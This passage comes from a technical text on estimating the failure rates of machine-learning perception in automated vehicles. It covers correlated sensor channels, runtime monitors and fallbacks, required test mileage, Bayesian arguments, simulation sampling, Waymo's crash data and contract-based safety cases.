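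For rarer events, the reduction in test distance is very large. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, start from one death per 250 million kilometres of human driving and, in their most lenient case, allow perception errors to cause a twentieth as many. Testing the whole system directly would require 15 billion kilometres without a death. If two channels fail independently, each would need about 260,000 kilometres of testing, which reduces the total distance by a factor of about 28,700.

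Mobileye's premise is weaker than full independence, requiring only that the rate at which two channels miss together is at most c times the product of their separate miss rates, for some constant c. It is "one-sided" because channels that miss together less often than independence predicts also satisfy it. A moderate c keeps the amount of testing manageable. If c is 100, each channel must fail at most once in 10,000 demands instead of once in 1,000, and the separate tests grow tenfold to about 37,000 demands, still far below 3 million.

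The difficulty is in establishing c, which takes as many demands in ordinary driving as testing the whole system directly. An engineer could look at every demand on which the camera channel failed and count how often the other channel failed too. If c is 1, the other channel may fail on at most one in 1,000 of those demands, and confirming that takes about 3,000 camera failures. The camera fails once in 1,000 demands, so collecting 3,000 failures takes 3 million demands. If c is 100, the engineer needs only 300 camera failures, but the camera then fails only once in 10,000 demands, so the total is again 3 million.

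The saving has to come from other evidence, such as the physical argument in Mobileye's paper. Radar works well in bad weather but may fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow may cause a camera to miss objects, and may cause lidar to report objects that aren't there when particles in the air reflect its light. These differences are a good reason to expect less dependence than between two cameras, but they don't give a value for c. Later processing can also undo the benefit. If developers filter out weak lidar reflections to suppress false detections in snow, the filter may also remove reflections from a pedestrian in a dark coat, so the lidar would miss objects in the same weather as the camera.

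Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten characters and small photographs, varying their training data, architecture and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. If two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands had that correlation, they would fail together on about 0.06% of demands, and the second channel would prevent only 40% of failures. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. The results show that separate training does not guarantee independence, but they do not determine the error correlation for a real camera and radar, because the experiments used toy sensors and easy images.

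A developer can test the premise more efficiently by collecting failures on purpose. The developer could search its recordings for camera failures, add more from test tracks with artificial rain, low sun and unusual objects, and replay each case through the radar-lidar channel. Collecting three hundred such cases is feasible. The result is valid only if the cases resemble the camera's failures in service, so the developer should report it separately for each cause. Logs of disagreements between the channels help find failures of a single channel, but they do not contain joint failures, because the channels agree when both miss an object. Finding joint failures requires human labels, another sensor or later images in which the missed object is obvious.

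Shared definitions can also make channels fail together, and examining the physics of the channels would not reveal this dependence. Rovai describes a data pipeline that counted disagreements between two satellite catalogues in two ways, using different programming languages and data structures. Both methods gave 932, but a later check found 220. Both had imported the same list of status codes, which treated some docked satellites as still orbiting separately. When Rovai asked AI models to write independent checks, 72 of 75 reproduced the wrong count. In a car, a labelling guide that excludes people on mobility scooters from the class "pedestrian" could cause the same error in the camera channel, the radar-lidar channel and the test results.

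Dividing a validation target among channels is a recognised option for systems covered by ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) requires engineers to first verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their statistical model. It also warns that it may be difficult to combine the separate results into one level of confidence for the system.

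### Residual risk with a monitor and a fallback

A monitor checks a component while it runs and switches the system to a fallback when something seems wrong. The fallback may be a less efficient but trusted component, or a planned manoeuvre such as an emergency stop. Four numbers determine how much the arrangement helps:

- p is the probability that the component fails dangerously on a demand.
- d is the detection rate, the share of those failures for which the monitor raises an alarm in time.
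- a is the false-alarm rate, the share of all other demands on which it raises an alarm.
- f is the probability that switching to the fallback leads to harm.

If every undetected failure causes harm, the residual risk per demand is:

R = p(1 − d) + [p·d + (1 − p)·a] · f

The first term covers failures that the monitor misses, and the second covers every use of the fallback, whether or not it was necessary. For a component that fails once in 1,000 demands, the formula gives:

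| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harm per use of fallback | Harm from missed failures, per million demands | Harm from fallback, per million | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.1% | 100 | 21 | 121 |
| 90% | 2% | 1% | 100 | 209 | 309 |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 100 | 1,008 | 1,108 |
| 99% | 10% | 1% | 10 | 1,009 | 1,019 |

A monitor that catches 90% of failures reduces the risk by a factor of about eight in the second row but makes the system more dangerous in the fourth. Raising detection to 99% in the fourth row still leaves the system more dangerous than it would be without the monitor, because nearly all the harm comes from false alarms. At a detection rate of 90% and a fallback risk of 1%, the monitor reduces the overall risk only if its false-alarm rate is below about 8.9%. The fallback risk f could be high if, for example,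 the fallback is to stop in a motorway lane.

The formula also assumes that the fallback is equally risky after true and false alarms. Suppose fog has caused the main system to fail, and the fallback uses the same camera. If 20% of true alarms then end in harm, the total in the second row rises from 121 to about 300. The fallback is in effect a second channel, and its failures can depend on the main system's.

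A monitor can raise fewer false alarms by ignoring errors that create no hazard. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, therefore predict violations of a system requirement rather than component errors. For a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the centre line, their monitor forecasts the aircraft's next few distances from the line, using its recent distances, the learned component's recent outputs and the conditions. It produces a range of possible values and relies on the pessimistic end. The forecast must extend far enough ahead to give the system or pilot time to react, because a later alarm does not count as a detection.

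### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Researchers have evaluated monitors with many different scores. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three common ones. In the simplest version, each is a share of all the inputs tested:

- **Safety gain** is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor rejects its output, or p·d.
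- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, or p(1 − d).
- **Availability cost** is the share on which the component is right but the monitor rejects its output, or (1 − p)·a.

In the simple version, which treats the fallback as harmless, safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's original error rate, and dividing safety gain by that rate gives the detection rate. The general definitions compare everything that happens to the system afterwards with and without the monitor, so safety gain can be negative if unnecessary alarms cause enough harm.

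Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the simple version to a network that locates the runway in landing-approach images. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, under a strict rule that its box must overlap the correct one by at least 0.7. They tested three monitors. A position monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the approach path that defines the operational design domain. An image monitor rejects images whose brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. An internal monitor, similar in principle to the TaxiNet check, compares values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections.

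| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48.0% | 40.8% |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, are less encouraging. A monitor that rejected images at random would catch a share of the errors equal to the share of images it rejected, and the position and image monitors hardly did better. Only the internal monitor was clearly informative, catching errors at nearly twice the random rate. Among images all three accepted, the network was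 still wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without monitors.

This comparison slightly disadvantages the position monitor, which is meant to enforce the domain whether or not the network is right outside it. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

A random monitor is a useful baseline, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) included one in its tests on road images. For missed objects in general, two of the standard monitors did no better than the random one. The paper's proposed monitor, which learns readable rules about weather, lighting and image quality, rarely raised unnecessary alarms. For the misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car ahead, its availability cost was 0.032, compared with 0.43 for the random monitor, but it caught none of these misses, so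 its safety gain was zero.

Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the monitor can enhance safety, and attribute the low gain to having already restricted the detector to conditions in which it works well. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain and no availability cost. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor, since all of them check the same detector, but the total varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Small differences between the monitors are therefore not reliable.

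### Detection rates for new kinds of failure

The detection rate d is an average over the failures in a test set, so it changes when the mixture of failures changes. Dario and colleagues demonstrated this by altering their test images. The table gives the detection rates that follow from their scores:

| Change to the images | Images with network errors | Errors caught by image monitor | Images rejected by image monitor | Errors caught by internal monitor |
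|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Medium random noise | 60.0% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The internal monitor caught a fifth of errors on the original images but only 6% on noisy ones, even though the network failed three times as often on those. The image monitor caught every error on noisy images by rejecting every noisy image, which is sensible if a camera is broken. On blurred images, it caught a smaller share of errors than random rejection would have. A developer who had tested it only on fog and noise would have expected it to catch more than 95% of errors.

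Retraining the component can lower its monitor's detection rate even if the roads stay the same. Suppose a detector fails on 1,000 demands per million. Its monitor recognises 900 of these failures, all in dark images, and misses the other 100. The developers collect more dark images and retrain the detector, which eliminates 810 of the 900 failures in dark images. The detector now fails on only 190 demands per million, but the monitor still misses 100 of them, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 47%. An engineer who kept the old detection rate would estimate 19 undetected failures per million instead of 100. Guerin and colleagues therefore warn that their scores apply only to the particular model and operating domain tested.

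Good components also fail rarely, so there are few failures on which to measure d. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 known failures, its measured miss rate is 10%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 20%, which would double the first term of the risk formula. The 50 failures are also not a random sample if engineers found them because they were easy to notice.

For a more cautious estimate, engineers can leave out one kind of failure at a time when tuning the monitor, then test it on that kind. They can use the lowest detection rate in the formula instead of the average. To include the effects of the fallback, they can run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, as described in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). Each pair of runs shows whether the monitor prevented a dangerous event or intervened unnecessarily, and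 whether the intervention caused harm.

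## Testing the whole system and learning from operation

All the methods so far estimate the system's failure rate from measurements of its parts, and each relies on assumptions about how the parts' errors combine. Testing the complete system avoids those assumptions, because the errors combine in the test as they do in service. For the "No Entry" sign detector, the binomial formula gave a rate of one unconfirmed sign in 20,000, but with clustered misses the true rate was about one in 150. An engineer who tested the complete system on 450 randomly chosen signs would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with about 2% if the formula were right.

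A large mistake in a composed estimate can therefore be found with relatively little testing. Confirming that a failure rate is very low takes far more testing, and for the strictest targets the amount required is infeasible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the engineer can rule out every value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The limit is the value at which:

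(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit is:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/n, or below 1% after 300 trials. The same rule works for hours or miles. The 3 becomes 4.7 if there is one failure and 6.3 if there are two.

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would require 3 billion hours without a failure. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 3 million hours a year, so the test would take 1,000 years, more than thirty times the fleet's service life. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

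The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, that test conditions match those in service, that somebody notices every failure and that failures are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

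### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, is the best-known application of the rule. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car has no higher a death rate, its developer needs 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

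That is the easiest of the three questions they asked:

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

In the last row, a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing. For deaths, this would take the hundred cars about 500 years.

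The 275-million-mile test would also fail many good cars. A car ten times as safe as the average driver would have a 26% chance of at least one death over that distance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by driving *before* they release the cars. In a mailing-list exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) objected to the assumption of only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and large fleets do shorten the wait, but a fleet of that size is already in public use, so the public takes the risk before the evidence arrives.

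### Littlewood and Strigini on very low failure rates

The difficulty was familiar from aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian inference, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, they derived:

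P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. Fixing each fault when it causes a failure brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. A developer's good record does not help much either. If ten out of ten earlier products met their targets, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one an 11/12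 chance of meeting its target.

Their objection to calculating a system's failure rate from those of its parts applies directly to learned systems. The calculation depends on a model of how the parts interact, and that model may contain the designer's mistakes. If some parts are redundant, the calculation also depends on how far their failures are linked, which is as hard to measure as the system's failure rate. Combining all these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but they judged the improvement far too small to meet the strictest requirements.

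Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They denied having set a fixed limit, although some readers had concluded that nobody could demonstrate a probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible by then, but the results were still open to doubt because the test equipment, or the software that decides whether each result is correct, might be faulty. Littlewood and Strigini also disagreed with people who cited their argument to defend certification without a demonstrated failure rate. If the evidence is too weak, they wrote, society can accept limited confidence, set a less strict requirement or leave the system undeployed.

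### Counting what was known before the test

Developers know something about a car before it first drives on the road, so Strigini and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines limited prior knowledge with results from operation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem.

In their example, the developers aim for a car a hundred times as safe as the average driver and are 90% confident that they have built one. They want 95% confidence in a weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as the average driver.

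An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a probability for every possible death rate, which nobody could justify. The conservative method starts with only the 90% belief that the car meets the goal, and finds the distribution consistent with it that gives the lowest final confidence. If no deaths occur, this distribution puts 90% of the belief exactly at the goal and the other 10% at a rate barely worse than a human driver's, because a bad car with that rate is the hardest to distinguish from a good one.

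The rest is a calculation of odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Over n miles, the good car is more likely than the bad one to avoid a death by a factor of e^((p − ε) × n), where p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε is the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. This factor reaches 2.11 when:

n = ln 2.11 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

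The answer depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The middle row is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the two kinds of confidence differ. Kalra and Paddock's confidence is how often a test would expose a car that was too dangerous. The Bayesian confidence is the probability that this car is safe enough, given the prior belief.

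After a single death, the same method raises the requirement in the first row from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical rule. The reason is a third assumption, that no car can have fewer than 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Once a death has occurred, the worst distribution puts the 90% at this floor, where a death would be almost impossible. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the requirement would be about 0.92 billion miles. The method is cautious, but the choice of floor, which hardly anyone could estimate, can change the answer by hundreds of millions of miles.

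The 90% itself needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, verification of simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Dong and colleagues add their estimates of component reliability. Composed estimates can therefore contribute to the prior if the assessor lowers it to allow for a wrong model, since the sign detector's formula was wrong by a factor of more than 100.

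The record of similar systems is the weakest of these sources for automated cars. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past products, an observer who began with no opinion and saw eight out of eight products succeed would be 90% confident that the next would succeed too. If those products were cars, each would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death to show by driving alone that it was a hundred times as safe as a human driver.

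### Simulating dangerous cases more often

A simulator can reduce the cost by spending less time on uneventful driving. The usual technique is importance sampling, in which engineers generate dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road and then give each result less weight. If situation x has probability P(x) on the road and Q(x) in the simulator, the estimate from n runs is:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ crash(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

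Here crash(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose dangerous situations make up 0.1% of driving, and a car crashes in 1% of them and in no other situations. Its true crash probability is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per situation. Engineers run 10,000 simulations and make half of them dangerous, which produces about 50 crashes. To correct for this oversampling, they weight each crash by 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to produce 50 crashes, 500 times as many.

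The most prominent demonstration of faster testing for automated driving was *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Feng, Sun and colleagues. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. Because almost every moment of normal traffic is uneventful, they trained the networks only on the critical moments. They then drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as in natural traffic. At those rates, a test equivalent to 275 million miles would require between 2,750 and 275,000 miles of driving.

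*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that scenario-based testing needs firmer rules on when to stop, how to estimate the remaining risk and what to claim about a simulator's realism.

Errors in the weights carry over directly to the estimate. If dangerous situations in the example actually make up 0.3% of driving, the true crash probability is three times the estimate, and running more simulations will not correct the error. With many factors, the weight is often a product of one ratio per factor. If each of 20 ratios is 10% too low, the product is too low by a factor of about 8.2.

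Sampling too many rare conditions at once can also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose 20 independent factors are each difficult 10% of the time, and engineers make each difficult in half of the simulations. All 20 are easy in 12% of real driving but in only about one simulation in a million. If the car sometimes crashes when all 20 are easy, a million simulations will probably include no such crash, and the estimate will be too low. If one does occur, it will have a weight of about 127,000 and dominate the result. It is safer to alter only a few factors at the moments when they matter.

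The simulator can also be wrong. If its pedestrians always look before they cross, importance sampling will produce a precise crash rate that doesn't apply to roads where some pedestrians don't look. Engineers can partly check the simulator by comparing how often more common events, such as hard braking, occur in it and on the road. Agreement makes the simulator more credible, but crashes may depend on details that this comparison doesn't test.

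### Waymo's record

Waymo now has enough driverless miles to measure injury rates directly. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. The company put the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The analysis covers driving through June 2026.

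Together the two figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. If the human benchmark is correct, the reduction is too large to be due to chance, and allowing for chance variation in the 185 crashes puts it between about 79% and 85%.

The benchmark for human driving is less certain than the count of Waymo's crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, separately compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. It found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

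The lower rate is based on 64 of the 736 crashes reported for Waymo's vehicles in the period, the ones the institute judged would have appeared in police records if people had been driving. If it had counted 128, the reduction would have been 37%. The human rate is also uncertain, because about half of all crashes and a third of injuries are never reported to the police. Still, the institute's result for injuries is similar to Waymo's, which makes it harder to dismiss Waymo's figure as a product of the company's own method.

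The average also combines very different results across cities. The crash rate was lower than for human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was small.

At the 2013 national death rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so a fleet at least as safe would have too few deaths to measure its death rate well. The record also combines many software versions and covers only the roads where the cars drove.

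An average can also hide a particular weakness. In June 2026 Carscoops reported that Waymo's driving system could not spot a closed freeway.

Even if such a weakness led to injuries, the average might barely change. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involved a closure, and injury crashes on those miles were 100 times as frequent as the average for human drivers. Over 271 million miles, that would add about ten crashes to the 185, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. The low average is good evidence that the service has prevented injuries overall, but a hazard such as closed freeways needs its own limit.

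### Detecting change after deployment

Engineers would find a fleet's problems late if they tracked only injuries, so they also track leading indicators. These are events that happen more often than injuries and should increase before injuries do, such as near misses, hard braking and monitor alarms.

Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours a month and has one injury crash per million hours and one near miss per thousand hours. If a software update doubles both rates, near misses rise from about 100 to 200 in the first month, far more than chance would explain. Injury crashes rise from one every ten months to one every five, a change that could take years to establish.

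An indicator such as hard braking is useful only while its relation to harm stays the same. A car does not brake for a pedestrian it doesn't detect, so an update that makes the detector miss more people could reduce hard braking and increase collisions. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements (when a human driver takes over from the system), though they say the trend can help with planning. A team should check each indicator against the crashes it has recorded and search a random sample of recordings for missed pedestrians.

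Operating conditions can also change while the software stays the same. If a fleet begins to encounter a larger share of its pedestrians at night, when its detector misses more of them, the overall miss rate rises even though no single image looks unusual. Engineers who know the miss rate for each situation can recalculate the overall rate from the new shares, without new tests. CUBICS can also use field observations to update the rate for each situation, but those observations need correct labels.

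Unusual images need a different check. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a line of vehicles that follow a human-driven leader and read speed-limit signs with a neural network. A method called SafeML compares each image with the training images and flags it if any of the three colour channels differs significantly. A probabilistic model combines the flag with speed, distance and sensor quality to choose one of six safety states, the last of which triggers a fallback.

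This adds doubt about the network to the risk estimate while the vehicle is running. But the test measures how unfamiliar the image is, which may have little to do with whether the network is wrong. With a 1% threshold for each channel, it could also flag up to 3% of ordinary images.

All these updates depend on detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override the planner. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary, so engineers must reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. Some logs record that a failure occurred but not whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to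 use them cautiously. Carscoops reports that Eric Teoh, lead author of the insurance institute's study, considers current US data collection inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

### Which evidence survives retraining

Retraining a single component does not make all the earlier evidence worthless. Suppose a developer retrains the camera detector and changes nothing else in the car:

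| Evidence | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Brake tests and the lidar's own miss rates | Still valid in the same conditions |
| How often each situation occurs | Still valid if routes and driving style stay the same |
| Labelled test images | Reusable if the developer kept them out of training |
| The camera's miss rates and how long misses last | Measure again |
| Joint misses by camera and lidar | Measure again |
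| The monitor's detection rate for camera errors | Measure again |
| Tests of steering and braking that use the camera | Repeat, since new errors lead to new situations |
| The fleet's crash record | Evidence about the old version, useful only as a prior |

Replaying the old version's failures is a sensible first test, but it cannot reveal new failures. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure.

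Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record carries over. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The distance that the new version needs for the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
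|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the old version started with 90% confidence that it had met a very strict goal, while the new one has only the weaker claim of being no worse. An assessor who could justify the same 90% confidence for the new version directly would be better off starting again, which would require 69 million miles.

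A car's operating conditions can also change while the car stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through winter and now needs a safety claim for summer. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, and more winter driving soon stops helping. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

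Miles driven before an update provide little evidence about the new version, so a developer can release the update gradually to limit the harm if it is bad. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to a new aircraft type. The first approval requires only enough confidence for a few aircraft to fly for six months, and that experience then supports another six months with a larger fleet. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that a system will operate without failure in the future, which could support such decisions.

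Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide to how large each step should be. If a new version has driven a million miles without an injury crash, and the developer has no other evidence, it has a 91% chance of driving the next 100,000 miles without one and a 50% chance of driving the next million without one. Each step should therefore be small compared with the distance already driven, and the developer must be able to return the fleet to the old version if the new one fails.

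## Combining component evidence into a system safety case

By the time a vehicle is ready for service, its developer may have miss rates for the detector, a proof about the controller, the supplier's brake tests and a record of trial driving. The safety case has to combine this evidence into one argument about the whole vehicle. The most developed method gives each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. If the guarantees together rule out a harmful event, the event can happen only when a guarantee or an assumption fails. Contracts can also include probabilities. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) showed that engineers can still combine such contracts component by component, which makes modular reliability analysis possible.

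### The four premises

Suppose the operator of an automated taxi wants to claim that it will not hit a pedestrian who steps out at least 15 metres ahead. Five components have contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No dense fog; speed at most 10 m/s | Reports the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds, with a position error of at most 0.5 metres |
| Planner | Reported positions are right to within 0.5 metres | Orders full braking within 0.1 seconds if the pedestrian is in or near the taxi's path |
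| Controller | – | Passes the order to the brakes within 0.1 seconds; keeps speed at or below 10 m/s |
| Brakes | No ice | Slow the taxi by at least 6 m/s every second |
| Domain monitor | – | Keeps the taxi out of ice and dense fog |

The argument that the taxi is safe then has four premises:

1. Each component meets its contract with a stated probability.
2. Other components or the environment meet each contract's assumptions.
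3. The contracts together imply that the system is safe.
4. No relevant hazard lies outside the contracts.

The stated probabilities must refer to the same events as the claim, which here are occasions when a pedestrian steps out. Under the usual definition, a component meets its contract whenever the contract's assumptions fail. Ice violates the brake contract's assumptions, so every test on ice would count as a success, however far the taxi slid. A high probability of meeting the contract is therefore weak evidence of safety unless something else ensures that the assumptions hold.

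In the table, the domain monitor keeps the taxi away from ice and fog, the controller limits its speed, and perception supplies positions accurate enough for the planner. If the brake supplier had also assumed at least 3 millimetres of tyre tread, no component would guarantee that, so the operator would have to ensure it through inspections. The calculation would then have to include the chance that an inspector misses a worn tyre.

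Components that exchange data must also agree on what the data mean. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that an interface has to fix units, coordinate systems, periods of validity and the treatment of unknown objects, as well as the data format. For example, the perception component might give a pedestrian's sideways position relative to the camera, while the planner interprets it as relative to the centre of the lane. Both components could pass their own tests, but the planner might wrongly place the pedestrian on the pavement.

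Simple arithmetic shows that the contracts imply safety in the model. They allow delays of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5 seconds, during which the taxi travels 5 metres. It then needs 8.3 metres to stop, for a total of 13.3 metres, which is less than 15. A computer can check a proof of this kind, but *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) repeats an old warning that a proof connects a system with a model and cannot show that the model matches the world. The model here has a flat road. If the supplier measured the brakes on level ground, a 12% downhill slope would reduce the braking to about 4.8 metres per second every second, and the taxi would need more than 15 metres in total.

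The claim also does not cover a pedestrian who steps from behind a van 9 metres ahead. Even if all five components met their contracts, the taxi would hit that person. A sixth contract could require the planner to slow to 7.5 metres per second beside parked vans, which would cut the stopping distance to 8.4 metres. However, engineers can add such contracts only for hazards they have thought of.

### Adding up the chances of failure

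The union bound limits the chance that any contract fails:

P(at least one contract fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that contract i fails. The bound does not require the failures to be independent. If two contracts fail on the same occasion, the sum counts that occasion twice, so the sum can overestimate the true probability but not underestimate it. For example, five contracts that each fail with probability at most 10⁻⁴ give a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁴. If their failures always coincided, the true probability would be at most 10⁻⁴.

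The five limits come from tests, and any of them may be wrong. If each limit has 99% confidence, each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so by the same bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. The five contracts therefore support a failure probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence.

Those two numbers must be kept separate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write such a guarantee as P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where ε is the limit on the error rate and δ is the chance that the guarantee is false. A better component lowers ε, while more testing of the same component can lower δ. The same test results can also support a lower ε with a higher δ, or the reverse. For example, about 46,000 tests without a failure support an error-rate limit of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence,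 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 95%, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at 99.9%.

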